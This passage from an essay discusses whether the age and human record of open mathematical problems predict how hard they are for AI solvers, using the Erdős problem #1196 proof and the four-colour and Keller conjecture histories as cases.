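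Failure also puts an upper limit on the plausible rate. A problem with *hE* above 3 has less than a 5% chance of still being open, since exp(−3) is about 0.05. If it is still open, one can therefore rule out any rate above 3/*E* with 95% confidence.

Two hypothetical problems, A and B, are both 60 years old. A few people have spent a total of 0.1 expert-years, or about five weeks, on problem A. Others have spent 500 expert-years on problem B, the equivalent of about eight people working on it full time for all 60 years.

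| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 60 years | 60 years |
| Effort *E* | 0.1 expert-years | 500 expert-years |
| Highest rate that failure leaves possible (3/*E*) | 30 per expert-year | 0.006 per expert-year |
| Average work needed at that rate | 12 days | 167 expert-years |
| Chance that one more month of expert work succeeds | At most 92% | At most 0.05% |

The record of problem A is compatible with one expert solving it in under two weeks, while the record of problem B almost rules that out. The two limits differ by a factor of 5,000, even though the problems are the same age, because the formula does not include age. Age matters only as a clue to how much work people have done, and it is a poor clue for an obscure problem.

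If a machine's run on a problem accomplished as much as an expert does in a month, the last row would apply to the machine too, assuming that whatever is hard for people is also hard for the machine.

The limit for problem A is only an upper limit. Five weeks of failure are as compatible with a very easy problem as with an impossible one, so neglect leaves a problem's difficulty uncertain and is not evidence that the problem is easy. Neglect may even be a sign of difficulty, because mathematicians do not spread their effort at random. An expert who drops a problem after an afternoon may have seen that every known method fails on it. The model does not account for this possibility.

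The model also counts all effort equally. Work done before a useful technique was discovered is weak evidence of how hard the problem would be to solve now, so some of problem B's 500 expert-years may need to count for much less. The same is true of work in the wrong direction. If nearly everyone tried to prove a conjecture, almost no effort may have gone into disproving it.

The biggest practical difficulty is that nobody records *E*, and an estimate of it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. An error that large would not eliminate the gap between problems A and B, but it could invalidate a comparison between two moderately studied problems.

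### Old problems that people did work on

Bloom himself has objected that some old problems have also had a great deal of work. After AI models solved a number of the easier Erdős problems, he saw people conclude that all of the problems were trivial and had stayed open only because nobody had tried them. On 16 April 2026 he replied with a post on his website titled, partly as a joke, "Top 10 Erdős Problems".

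He recalls the episode in Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. He writes that mathematicians have studied many of Erdős's problems intensively for decades, and that their attempts have produced deep techniques even where the problem remained open. Those techniques are useful evidence for estimating *E*, because people do not develop them for a problem that everyone has ignored.

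Bloom's list is consistent with the attention view. Tao claimed only that we can't tell from an old problem's age whether it has been neglected, not that all old problems have been. For a problem on the list, people who hold this view would give nearly the same advice as Dean and Naibo, which is to take the human failures seriously. The two views differ over the hundreds of problems with no history of failed attempts.

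The list also provided an early test of the view, and the result was mixed. Bloom expected AI to eventually make progress on at least a couple of the ten on the list. About a month later, OpenAI's model disproved one of them, the unit distance conjecture, which Noga Alon believes every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about. A defender of the view can answer that most of this work had gone into trying to prove the conjecture, as Bloom thinks likely. But that answer came after the result, and if people may decide afterwards which effort counts, they can call any problem a machine solves neglected, and the view no longer predicts anything.

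Heavily studied problems were still a small minority of AI's successes. According to Epoch AI, Bloom estimates that by August 2026 AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems whose solutions would have merited a paper in a high-level journal. This pattern fits the attention view, but it also fits the expectation that machines will solve easy problems first. Telling these explanations apart would require neglected problems that are hard and well-studied problems that are easy, but easy problems seldom stay open for long once they are well studied.

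The searches have also left many of the listed problems open. In *Erdős problems in the AI era*, Willems counts 576 resolved problems and 645 unresolved ones on 17 October 2026. The website had listed 685 as open a year earlier, but Bloom and his contributors added more than a hundred problems in between, some of which may already have been solved. The core of difficult problems that Bloom hoped to uncover is presumably among the 645, along with an unknown number that nobody has seriously tried yet.

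## The view that difficulty depends on the solver

Not every old problem that an AI model has solved had been neglected. Specialists had tried Erdős problem #1196, a question about sets of whole numbers that dates from 1966, and had published partial results on it. In April 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro solved it in about 80 minutes. Perhaps the problem was hard for the specialists but not for the model.

People who think difficulty depends on the solver say that one conjecture can be harder than another for a mathematician but easier for a machine. They reject the idea of a single scale of difficulty, on which all solvers would rank problems in the same order and a stronger solver would just get further up the list.

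### Difficulty measured in hints

Gowers suggests a way to measure difficulty in his contribution to Alon and colleagues. He runs a group in Cambridge that works on automatic theorem proving, and he calls the idea "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Gowers replaces the program with a list of hints and the computer with an expert:

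1. The difficulty of a proof is the number of bits, *k*, in the shortest sequence of hints from which an expert could rebuild it. One bit is enough for one yes-or-no choice.
2. An expert without the hints could try every possible sequence of *k* bits. There are 2^*k* of them, so a short hint saves little work and a long one saves a great deal.
3. Even with the right hints, rebuilding the proof takes some time, *t*. Gowers therefore suggests a cost of something like 2^*k* + *t*.

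He points out that this formula leaves out the time needed to explore the tree of possible hints. If an expert has to follow each wrong hint for an hour before seeing that it fails, the total time is closer to 2^*k* hours plus *t*.

Gowers counts the bits by imagining a "hint book" that gives the shortest codes to the most commonly useful advice. "Look for a counterexample" might have the code 0 and "look for a proof" the code 1. But some short hints help more than their length would indicate, because they suggest something the expert would hardly have considered. Some simple proofs took a long time to find because they use ideas that seem to have "no right to work".

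Gowers says that such hints should count for more, but he gives no formula. By the standard formula in information theory, a hint is worth −log₂ *p* bits to a solver who gave it probability *p*. The hint "look for a counterexample" is worth one bit to someone who thought a conjecture equally likely to be true or false, and 6.6 bits to someone who thought there was only a 1% chance that it was false. Gowers had thought a little about the unit distance problem himself, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture.

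This correction makes difficulty depend on the solver, because different solvers give the same hint different probabilities. But when Gowers asks whether people can still find proofs of greater complexity than AI can, he assumes that their proofs can be compared on a common scale.

The measure also cannot rate an open problem, because nobody can count the hints for a proof that has not been found. It can still explain why a solved problem was hard.

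### A toy example

Suppose a proof starts with an unusual opening move, followed by ten yes-or-no choices that no solver can foresee. Solver B makes the opening move out of habit and needs only 10 bits of hints. Solver A sees the move as one of 1,024 equally unlikely options, so A needs another 10 bits to find it. The numbers are invented:

| | Solver A | Solver B |
|---|---|---|
| Bits for the opening move | 10 | 0 |
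| Bits for the other choices | 10 | 10 |
| Trials (2^*k*) | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |
| Time at one trial a minute | About 2 years | About 17 hours |

The difference is a factor of about a thousand, although B is no cleverer than A. If each needs another 5,000 minutes to rebuild the proof, the factor falls to about 175.

Another proof might start with a move that A makes out of habit and B does not. The figures would then swap. A would find the first proof harder and B would find the second harder, so no single scale could rank the two proofs correctly for both A and B.

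A difference in habit is also easy to remove. Once somebody tells A about the opening move, both solvers need the same 10 bits. So A's long failure mostly reflected A's habits and was weak evidence about B's chances.

### What people, SAT solvers and language models do well

Real solvers differ in more than their opening moves. The table compares three kinds of solver on six abilities that matter for open problems.

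| Ability | Human mathematicians | SAT solvers | Language models of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of literature | Strong in their own field, patchy elsewhere | None | Very wide |
| Patience | Limited by time and motivation | Limited by the computing budget | Limited mostly by the computing budget |
| Trying unlikely routes | Seldom for long | No notion of an unlikely route | Often |
| Exhaustive checking | Very slow | Very good, if the problem is finite | Unreliable alone, better with programs they write |
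| Building new theory | Good | None | Little sign of it by May 2026 |
| Sustaining long arguments | Good, but mistakes accumulate | Very long, in tiny steps | A few pages in May 2026, much more by November |

The difference in breadth comes partly from specialisation. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, suggests in Alon and colleagues that some well-known problems stayed open because the solution needed ideas from a field that the people working on them didn't know. By contrast, he considers the models' knowledge of existing mathematics superhuman (Castelvecchi, 2026, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*). A SAT solver has no such knowledge and, like EQP, follows general rules, as Dean and Naibo point out.

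Pursuing unlikely routes often requires patience, because they usually take a lot of time and lead nowhere. Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly looked for a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, calls one promising kind of construction "very scary" for this reason. He thinks AI systems may be able to "play for longer and in more treacherous waters", though not yet reliably. Bloom says the models' most surprising results often come from persevering with paths that a person might have dismissed. Both were commenting on a success, and neither had a comparable record of the unlikely routes that models had tried without success.

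According to Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, Tao wanted to know which of 4,694 algebraic laws imply which others, which left about 22 million possible implications to settle. No group of people could check that many by hand, but a SAT solver suits this kind of exhaustive checking when each case is finite. Language models are less dependable checkers. Castelvecchi reports that when they review a proof, they miss many errors and also find some that don't exist. They can partly compensate by writing programs, and the transcripts that Epoch AI publishes include the code its models ran.

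In May 2026, mathematicians had their clearest advantage over machines in building new theory. In Litt's field, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, a clever argument seldom settles a well-known open problem without new theory, and he said AI had so far had minimal impact there. Gowers guessed that AI would soon be good at building theories too. A SAT solver cannot introduce a concept, because it starts from a formula that somebody else has written.

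Long arguments pose a different difficulty for people. In the online Polymath projects that Hartnett describes, dozens of mathematicians combined their work into a single proof, but each extra participant made a mistake more likely, and a moderator had to check everything. A SAT solver, however, can produce a derivation far too long for anyone to read, provided every step is tiny.

Of the models' abilities, handling long arguments changed most quickly. In May 2026, Castelvecchi put the limit at three or four pages. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind told him that the company's internal models might soon manage ten pages but could not yet manage a hundred. Six months later, Alpöge and Claude produced their 17 million lines of Lean for the Riemann hypothesis. Lines of Lean are not equivalent to pages of ordinary mathematics, and Alpöge chose the approach, but anyone who had used the May figure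 to judge which problems AI couldn't solve would have been badly wrong.

### Erdős problem #1196

A set of whole numbers is *primitive* if none of its members divides another, as in {6, 10, 15} or the set of all primes. Erdős measured the size of such a set by adding 1/(*n* ln *n*) over its members *n*. He proved in 1935 that this total never exceeds a fixed limit, and he later asked whether the primes have the largest total, about 1.637. Lichtman (2022), in *A proof of the Erdős primitive set conjecture*, showed that they do.

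Problem #1196 concerns primitive sets whose members are all large. Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured in 1966 that the largest possible total falls to 1 as the smallest allowed member grows. Lichtman had also proved the best existing upper bound, about 1.399. He had tried to prove the full conjecture and got stuck, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*.

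On 13 April 2026 Liam Price gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt, without knowing the problem's history. The model took about 80 minutes to find a proof and another 30 to write it up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. Lichtman called the raw output "quite poor", and experts had to work out what it meant. But the argument was correct, and the company Math Inc. later confirmed a version of it in Lean.

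The proof depends on *divisibility chains*, sequences such as 1, 2, 4, 12 in which each number divides the next. A primitive set can contain at most one number from any such chain. If a random process builds a chain upwards from 1, the probabilities that the chain contains each member of a primitive set therefore add up to at most 1. If the chain contains each large number *n* with a probability of almost exactly 1/(*n* ln *n*), the sum of 1/(*n* ln *n*) over a primitive set of large numbers cannot be much more than 1. That is the conjecture, so the proof only needs a random process with these probabilities.

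*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier work had used such a process without describing it that way. Read downwards, this older process always divides a number by its largest prime factor, so 12 leads to 4, then 2, then 1. It passes through some numbers with only about 56% of the probability needed, so the simplest version of the argument gives an upper bound of about 1.78 instead of 1. Tao (2026), in a blog post on the work with the same title, traces the loss to the process's bias towards numbers whose largest prime factor is unusually small.

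At each step, the process in GPT-5.4 Pro's proof divides the current number *n* by a prime power chosen at random. It chooses each power of a prime *p* that divides *n* with probability ln *p* / ln *n*. For example, it goes from 12 to 4 with a probability of 44%, and to 6 or 3 with a probability of 28% each. The probabilities add up to 1 because the logarithms of a number's prime factors add up to the logarithm of the number. When the process is run upwards from 1, it passes through large numbers with almost exactly the probability needed for the proof.

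### The shared first move

Tao told Scientific American that the people who had looked at the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". They had all begun with much the same sequence of moves, and he thought there had been "some kind of mental block".

People disagree about what that first move was. Castelvecchi reports that, according to several commenters, people began by translating the problem into the language of probability, whereas GPT kept to the original wording. Physics World gives a similar account but attributes the probabilistic framing to Erdős himself. Both accounts are a little puzzling, since the clearest way to explain the new proof also uses probability.

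The comments under *Erdős Problem #1196*, the problem's entry on Bloom's website, give a more precise answer. The entry credits the solution to GPT-5.4 Pro, prompted by Price. One commenter wrote that people had started by moving the problem to a continuous setting. Another objected that neither Erdős's 1935 argument nor the later ones built on it, such as Lichtman's, were continuous. The first commenter then revised the description, saying that the older arguments had mainly used each number's size and largest prime factor, while the new methods used all of its prime factors.

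Lichtman's own attempts fit this description. His 2022 proof also used the second-largest prime factor, and he had long wanted to extend this to the *k* largest. That led to a difficult optimisation problem involving *k*-dimensional integrals. He had periodically asked researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind about it, with mixed results when *k* was small. If they tried their models on it, which seems likely, the human version of the problem may have been harder for AI than the original.

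One success could still have been luck. A commenter on Bloom's page pointed out that people were running AI models thousands of times on Erdős problems and mostly reporting the runs that worked, and asked for repeat runs with all results published. Arb Research ran GPT-5.4 Pro on the problem ten times, asking it not to search the internet. Eight runs claimed a proof, after 38 to 67 minutes each. One of the other two ran for only two minutes and may have crashed. The commenter skimmed the results without checking every proof, and found that almost all of them used a random chain.

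None of the ten runs used the particular process from the first proof, so the model had several ways to finish once it had made the right opening move. In Gowers's terms, the hint "use a random chain" would give GPT-5.4 Pro very little information. If a solver makes a move unprompted in eight runs out of ten, a hint to make it provides about a third of a bit.

In many of the runs, the approach is named the Lubell method, after Lubell's short proof of a theorem about families of sets. That proof appeared in 1966, the same year as the conjecture, so one of the main ideas had been in print for all sixty years.

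Once people knew about the move, they used it too. With varying amounts of help from AI, Alexeev and colleagues settled several other conjectures about primitive sets and divisibility chains, and they found a shorter proof of Lichtman's 2022 theorem. The method has not worked on a related question of Erdős's about real numbers, which have no comparable order by divisibility.

### How much the profiles overlap

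Even the story of #1196 suggests that people and models have enough in common for the human record to reveal something about a machine's chances. OpenAI's published summary of the model's reasoning shows that it considered random chains early on, dropped them, and at one point began looking for counterexamples. When it returned to random chains, it used probabilities closer to those in the older human work, so it apparently tended toward the human approach too. The formula behind the final proof never appears in the summary, so nobody knows how the model found it.

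Language models learn from mathematics that people have published, and Castelvecchi reports that they still mostly reuse techniques from the literature. If every paper on a problem starts the same way, a model trained on those papers will probably start that way too. Models may even pick up people's discouragement, as Barreto and Price's experience with GPT-5.2 suggests.

GPT-5.4 Pro probably avoided the usual opening because only a small group had that habit. The formula the model used and Lubell's method were both well known in related parts of mathematics, but the people studying primitive sets had not combined them. A model trained on all these fields may be less likely to share a habit confined to one of them, but it is more likely to share a gap found across mathematics, such as a theory that nobody has built.

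This explanation rests on very few cases, but it gives another reason to give more weight to failures by people from many fields than to failures by specialists in one. A SAT solver has learned no habits from people, so when a problem is hard for both, the difficulty comes from the problem itself. Dean and Naibo argue, for example, that a problem will be hard for any solver if every proof is enormously long.

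A second toy calculation shows how much the overlap matters. Suppose the hints that problems require average 15 bits for people and 15 bits for a machine, with the same spread. Let *r* be the correlation between the two, so that *r* = 1 means the machine finds hard exactly what people find hard. If the human record suggests that a problem needs 25 bits, the usual linear estimate for the machine is 15 + 10*r* bits:

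| Correlation *r* | Estimated bits for the machine | Trials at that length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | About 34 million |
| 0.5 | 20 | About 1 million |
| 0 | 15 | About 33,000 |

The human record is useless only in the last row. With a correlation of 0.5, applying the human figure directly to the machine would overestimate the work by a factor of 32, and ignoring the record would underestimate it by the same factor.

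The view is hard to test because nobody knows the value of *r* for open problems. Like the attention view, it can explain any success afterwards, so it is useful only if it predicts successes and failures from a profile written down beforehand.

In May 2026, Gowers expected AI soon to solve many problems that people would struggle to dismiss as easier than they had looked. On 1 August, OpenAI announced results on ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade, and said it had spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, points out that the company did not reveal how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

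The human record still seems to have some value. As of 29 October, 51 of the 68 conjectures in Epoch AI's benchmark remained unsolved despite attempts by both mathematicians and AI models. This is consistent with a substantial overlap between the problems that are hard for people and those that are hard for machines, but it cannot show how large the overlap is, because the benchmark has no comparable set of problems that people found easy.

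## The four-colour theorem and Keller's conjecture, and who did the hard part

The four-colour problem was 124 years old when a computer helped complete its proof in 1976, long before language models existed. Keller's conjecture, which is about filling space with cubes, was 89 years old when a SAT solver settled its last open case in 2019. Someone who thinks difficulty depends on the solver could cite both as problems that were hard for people and easy for machines. Others would reply that people had already done the hard part. Each proof depends on a *finite reduction*, an argument that checking finitely many cases is enough to prove a general statement, and mathematicians spent decades looking for one before any computer could help.

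### Kempe's proof and its mistake

In 1852, while colouring a map of the counties of England, Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours were enough to make neighbouring counties differ. He wondered whether four are enough for every map, counting regions as neighbours only if they share a stretch of border rather than a single point. Thomas recounts in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998) that Guthrie's brother took the question to the mathematician Augustus De Morgan. De Morgan could not answer it.

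In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a barrister who had studied under the mathematician Arthur Cayley, published what looked like a proof of the four-colour theorem. He supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with the fewest countries, so any map with fewer countries would need at most four colours. He correctly proved that every map of the relevant kind contains a country with five or fewer neighbours. He then had to show that the smallest five-colour map cannot contain such a country.

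Suppose a smallest map that needs five colours contains a country with three neighbours. Removing that country leaves a smaller map, which four colours are enough to fill. The three neighbours use at most three of those colours, which leaves one for the missing country. Four colours are therefore enough for the whole map, which contradicts the assumption that it needs five.

If the missing country has four neighbours, they may use all four colours, say red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it. Kempe looked at all the countries that can be reached from the red neighbour through red and green countries alone. If the green neighbour is not among them, he could swap red and green throughout this group, which turns the red neighbour green and frees red for the missing country. If the green neighbour is among them, red and green countries separate the blue neighbour from the yellow one.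 He could then swap blue and yellow on the blue neighbour's side, which frees blue.

Mathematicians call a pattern of countries *reducible* if an argument like this shows that it cannot occur in the smallest map that needs five colours. A set of patterns is *unavoidable* if every map contains at least one of them. Kempe's set had four patterns: a country with two, three, four or five neighbours. If every pattern in an unavoidable set is reducible, no map needs five colours.

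Kempe's mistake was in the case of five neighbours. He made two swaps at once and overlooked that one swap can break up the chain of countries on which the other depends. Percy Heawood pointed this out in 1890 and rescued enough of the argument to prove that five colours always suffice. Mathematicians had little reason to work on the problem for eleven years because they thought Kempe had solved it, but those years are still counted in its age of 124 years.

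### Why there were thousands of cases

Nobody could show that a single country with five neighbours is reducible, so mathematicians looked for larger patterns to put in its place. In 1904 Paul Wernicke, a doctoral student in Göttingen, found two: a pair of five-neighbour countries side by side, and a five-neighbour country beside a six-neighbour one. Every map in which all countries have at least five neighbours contains one of these patterns. Robin Wilson, in his history of the proof, shows this by *discharging*, a method that treats numbers like electric charge:

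1. Give each country with *k* neighbours a charge of 6 − *k*. A five-neighbour country has a charge of 1, a six-neighbour country 0, a seven-neighbour country −1, and so on. A formula of Euler's implies that the charges add up to 12.
2. Suppose that a map contains neither of Wernicke's patterns. Each five-neighbour country then borders only countries with seven or more neighbours. Move one fifth of a unit from it to each of these, which leaves it with 0.
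3. A seven-neighbour country would need six such transfers to rise above zero. But if six of its seven neighbours were five-neighbour countries, two of them would be side by side, and the map contains no such pair. An eight-neighbour country starts at −2 and receives at most 8/5, so it stays below zero, as do all larger ones.
4. No country now has a positive charge, so the total cannot be 12. This is a contradiction, so every such map contains one of the two patterns.

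Sources disagree about who deserves credit for discharging. Thomas and Wilson attribute it to Heinrich Heesch, who developed it decades after Wernicke's work, while *Acyclic List Colouring Locally Planar Graphs* (2024) says that Wernicke pioneered it and Heesch made it systematic. Wernicke's set did not prove the theorem, because neither of his patterns is known to be reducible.

George Birkhoff found the first larger reducible pattern in 1913. It consists of four countries with five neighbours each, surrounded by a ring of six others. To prove it reducible, one must consider every way of colouring the ring. The ring has 732 colourings with four colours, but many differ only in which colour is called red and which blue, and just 31 are essentially different. Leaving out cases that are equivalent to others is called *symmetry breaking*. Of the 31 colourings, 16 extend directly to the four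 countries inside, and the other 15 do so after some of Kempe's swaps.

The work grows quickly with larger patterns, because each extra country in the ring roughly triples the number of colourings. A ring of 14 has 199,291 essentially different colourings, and a ring of 18 has more than 16 million.

Heesch seems to have been the first after Kempe to say publicly that one could prove the theorem by finding an unavoidable set of reducible patterns. In 1948 he lectured on the idea in Kiel. A student in the audience, Wolfgang Haken, remembered him saying that there might be ten thousand cases and that he had checked five hundred, at about one a day. At that rate, the rest would have taken 26 years.

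Kenneth Appel and Haken, who eventually completed the proof, recall that some other mathematicians suspected the conjecture could be neither proved nor disproved, because people had studied it for 80 years without success. Others thought any proof would be too long to write down. The first group judged the problem's difficulty by its age and reached the wrong conclusion. The second group was closer to the truth, at least for proofs written by hand.

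### Twelve hundred hours of computing

In 1965 Karl Dürre, a schoolteacher working with Heesch, had a program running in Hanover that tested patterns for reducibility. A typical pattern with a ring of 12 took about six hours, some with a ring of 13 took up to 61 hours, and testing rings of 14 was not feasible. He and Heesch estimated that all ten thousand cases might need up to 50,000 hours, or nearly six years of continuous running.

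A faster computer at Brookhaven National Laboratory could handle rings of 14. Yoshio Shimamoto, the laboratory's director of computing, found an argument that would have proved the theorem if one particular pattern was reducible in the simplest sense. In 1971 the computer ran for 26 hours and showed that the pattern was not. Haken announced in a lecture that he was giving up for the time being. Appel, a colleague at the University of Illinois with long programming experience, heard the lecture and offered to help.

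Most people working on the problem were collecting reducible patterns by the hundred, hoping to assemble them into an unavoidable set later. Appel and Haken instead looked first for an unavoidable set of patterns that were likely to be reducible, and left most of the testing until they had one. Heesch had made this possible by noticing three features that always seemed to prevent reduction. A program could spot these features quickly, whereas a full test of a large pattern took hours.

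Appel and Haken wrote their first discharging program in 1972 and revised it every couple of weeks for six months. They then spent more than a year proving on paper that their procedure would produce a finite set. By early 1975 the program was combining their tricks in ways they had not foreseen, often cleverer than what they would have tried themselves. They compare the program to a chess-playing machine.

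Late in 1975, Appel and Haken found that the discharging method needed a new structure. Rewriting the program would have been a huge task, so they did the discharging by hand instead. From January to June 1976 they worked through the possible surroundings of countries with positive charge. They tested the patterns they found on the computer, and changed the rules wherever no reducible pattern turned up. They changed the procedure about 500 times in total, and they say they could not have done this without quick results from the computer.

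The final proof depended on reducing 1,482 patterns, although later authors count 1,476. None had a ring larger than 14. Appel and Haken had examined some 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand and tested more than 2,000 patterns in 1,200 hours on three computers. They estimated that a person working full time would need five years to check the computer's output for one of the harder patterns by hand. They announced the result in *Every planar map is four colorable* (1976).

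Experts had rated Appel and Haken's method poorly. In 1974 Bill Tutte, a leading figure in the field, wrote that people who took this approach were real optimists. But Wilson reports that at least two rival efforts were expected to succeed within a year of Appel and Haken's announcement. When several groups come so close together, the date of the proof probably depends more on what has recently become available to all of them than on anyone's exceptional ability. These groups shared Heesch's plan and had computers that could carry it out.

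### The proof after 1976

Few mathematicians read the 1976 proof in detail. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check it, soon gave up, and constructed their own. They announced the result in *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem* (1996) and published the full version a year later. The new proof follows the same plan as the 1976 one, but with 633 patterns instead of 1,476 and 32 discharging rules instead of 487. A computer of the time could check it in several hours. Thomas says they found some of the rules by trial and error, with no geometric idea behind them. He also saw little hope of doing the reducibility part by hand.

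In 2005 Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research finished a formal proof of the whole theorem, written in the language Coq so that a program could check every step. The time he spent on each part gives a rough measure of how hard he found it. Testing whether a pattern is reducible involves about 20 million cases if its ring has size 14, and 137 of the 633 patterns are that large. Yet Gonthier reports in *Formal Proof* (2008) that reducibility was the easiest part to formalise and took "a few part-time months". The theory of how maps fit together in the plane, for which people usually rely on pictures, took a few years.

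Nobody seems to have found a different kind of proof of the four-colour theorem. *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) proves it with 2,822 patterns that all pass the simplest test of reducibility, and says that every existing proof follows Heesch's outline. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (March 2026) still uses discharging, reducible patterns and a computer.

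### How Keller's conjecture became finite

In 1930 Otto Heinrich Keller conjectured that when unit cubes fill a space of any dimension, all facing the same way and without overlapping, some two of them must share a complete face. In two dimensions the cubes are squares. The rows can slide against each other like bricks in a wall, but neighbouring squares in the same row still share a whole edge.

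Keller himself had stated something stronger, that every such tiling contains an unbroken column of cubes. Oskar Perron made the weaker version popular under Keller's name, according to Łysakowska and Przesławski (2008) in *Keller's Conjecture on the Existence of Columns in Cube Tilings of R^n*. In 1940 Perron proved the weaker version for up to six dimensions by working through cases. Keller had claimed a proof of the stronger version for the same dimensions in 1937, and he suspected that the stronger version was false in all higher dimensions.

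There are infinitely many ways to tile space, so nobody could settle dimension 7 by checking them all. Mathematicians reduced the problem to a finite one in stages. In 1986 Sándor Szabó showed that it is enough to study tilings that repeat every two units in each direction. In *n* dimensions, 2^*n* cubes determine such a tiling. In 1990 he and Keresztély Corrádi turned the question into one about *cliques* in graphs. A graph is a set of points with edges joining some pairs, and a clique is a set of those points in which an edge joins every pair.

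The points of the *Keller graph* G(*n*,*s*) are lists of *n* numbers from 0 to 2*s* − 1. Each list gives the position of a cube, measured in steps of 1/*s*. An edge joins two points if they meet two conditions:

- They differ by exactly *s* in at least one coordinate, which means that the two cubes, and their repeats, do not overlap.
- They differ in at least two coordinates, which means that the cubes do not share a complete face.

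A clique of 2^*n* points therefore describes a tiling in which no two cubes share a face, which refutes the conjecture in dimension *n*.

G(2,2) has 16 points, few enough to check by hand. The point (0,0) stands for a square at the origin, and (2,1) for a square one unit to the right and half a unit up. An edge joins these two points because the squares share only half a side. Edges also join (0,0) to (2,2), (2,3), (1,2) and (3,2), but no edge joins any two of these five neighbours. The same is true of every other point's neighbours, so the largest clique has two points, while a counterexample in the plane would need a clique of four.

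In 1992 Jeffrey Lagarias and Peter Shor found a clique of 1,024 points in G(10,2), which refuted the conjecture in dimension 10. John Mackey found a clique of 256 points in G(8,2) in 2002. A counterexample in one dimension leads to counterexamples in all higher ones, so only dimension 7 was left.

In seven dimensions, the obstacle was the size of *s*, the number of different offsets allowed in each direction. A periodic tiling can use up to 64, so the conjecture was equivalent to a statement about G(7,64). In 2011 a team used a supercomputer to settle the case *s* = 2, finding that the largest clique in G(7,2) has 124 points, four fewer than a counterexample needs. Andrzej Kisielewicz and Magdalena Łysakowska worked instead on reducing the number of offsets that had to be considered. According to Brakensiek and colleagues, Kisielewicz's *Rigid polyboxes and Keller's conjecture* (2013) reduced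 it from 64 to 6, his joint paper with Łysakowska, *On Keller's conjecture in dimension seven* (2014), reduced it to 4, and he reached 3 in 2017.

The question was now whether G(7,3) has a clique of 128 points. The graph has 279,936 points, which fall into 128 groups of 2,187. A clique of this size must contain exactly one point from each group. There are 3^896 ways to choose one point from each group, and that number has 428 digits.

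### The SAT proof

*The Resolution of Keller's Conjecture* (Brakensiek, Heule and colleagues, 2019) gives a logical formula that is satisfiable exactly when such a clique exists. Each of the 128 points has seven coordinates, each with three possible values within its group, which takes 128 × 7 × 3 = 2,688 true/false variables. Another 36,736 variables express how pairs of points compare, for a total of 39,424. The formula has 200,320 conditions, each requiring at least one item in a short list to be true.

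The solver could not handle the formula in this form, because it would have searched equivalent possibilities over and over. For example, listing the seven coordinates in a different order turns every clique into another clique of the same size. The solver could settle G(7,3) with standard symmetry-breaking software, but only after a few years of processor time.

Brakensiek and colleagues broke the symmetry by hand before using the solver. They adapted some of Perron's arguments from 1940 and used the fact that the conjecture holds in dimension 6 to show that if G(7,3) has a clique of 128 points, then some such clique contains (0,0,0,0,0,0,0), (3,1,0,0,0,0,0) and a third point with five of its seven coordinates known. These points determine some coordinates of three others. Of the nine coordinates that matter most in those three other points, three are already fixed, which leaves 3^6 = 729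 combinations. All but 25 of these are impossible or equivalent to another. Similar steps for other coordinates produced 21,557 separate cases for the solver.

To rely on as little earlier work as possible, they also ran the larger graphs G(7,4) and G(7,6):

| Graph | Variables | Conditions | Cases | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(7,3) | 39,424 | 200,320 | 21,557 | 43 |
| G(7,4) | 43,008 | 265,728 | 37,160 | 77 |
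| G(7,6) | 50,176 | 399,232 | 38,616 | 82 |

None of the three graphs has a clique of 128 points, so the conjecture is true in dimension 7. For G(7,3), the average case took about seven seconds and the hardest a little over an hour. If "a few" years of processor time means three, the extra symmetry breaking cut that time by a factor of about 600. The team might still have managed this graph without it, because their 480 processors could have done three years of processor time in under three days if the work had divided evenly. For the two larger graphs, the standard software left a much harder search.

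The solver also produced proofs that no clique exists, and a formally verified program checked them. The proofs for G(7,6) take up 224 gigabytes, but nearly 90% of the steps were unnecessary. The team thinks a single proof of about 20 gigabytes is possible. The first symmetry-breaking step and the reduction from tilings to graphs rely on ordinary human proofs, which programs did not check.

### What the ages measured

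The table divides the years for which each problem was open. Some of the boundaries are a matter of judgement.

| | Four-colour theorem | Keller's conjecture, dimension 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Years open | 124 (1852–1976) | 89 (1930–2019) |
| Waiting for a plan to make it finite | 96, until Heesch's lecture in 1948 | 60, until the Keller graphs in 1990 |
| Waiting for hardware or solvers | 17, until Dürre's program in 1965 | At most 6, from 2013 to 2019 |
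| Reductions and machines both improving | 11, from 1965 to 1976 | 23, from 1990 to 2013 |
| The machine's own work, within those years | 1,200 hours | 43 processor hours |

For most of the time that each problem was open, no plan for a finite check existed. The four-colour calculation took 1,200 hours, or 50 days, which is about a tenth of one per cent of the 124 years the problem was open. The age of either problem would have been almost useless to an evaluator trying to predict how long the calculation would take.

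One could place the first boundary elsewhere. Kempe already had both unavoidable sets and reducible patterns in 1879, so the wait for the idea arguably lasted only 27 years. But nobody had a list of patterns that were all reducible until June 1976, and by that measure the wait for a human reduction lasted the full 124 years.

Better methods and faster computers can also partly substitute for each other. Appel and Haken reckoned that each extra country in the ring multiplied the computing time by four. Early estimates had suggested rings of up to 18 countries, but better discharging reduced the maximum to 14. For the largest patterns, this saved as much time as using a computer 4^4 = 256 times as fast. Without this improvement, the proof might have had to wait for such a computer, and the delay would have been attributed to hardware.

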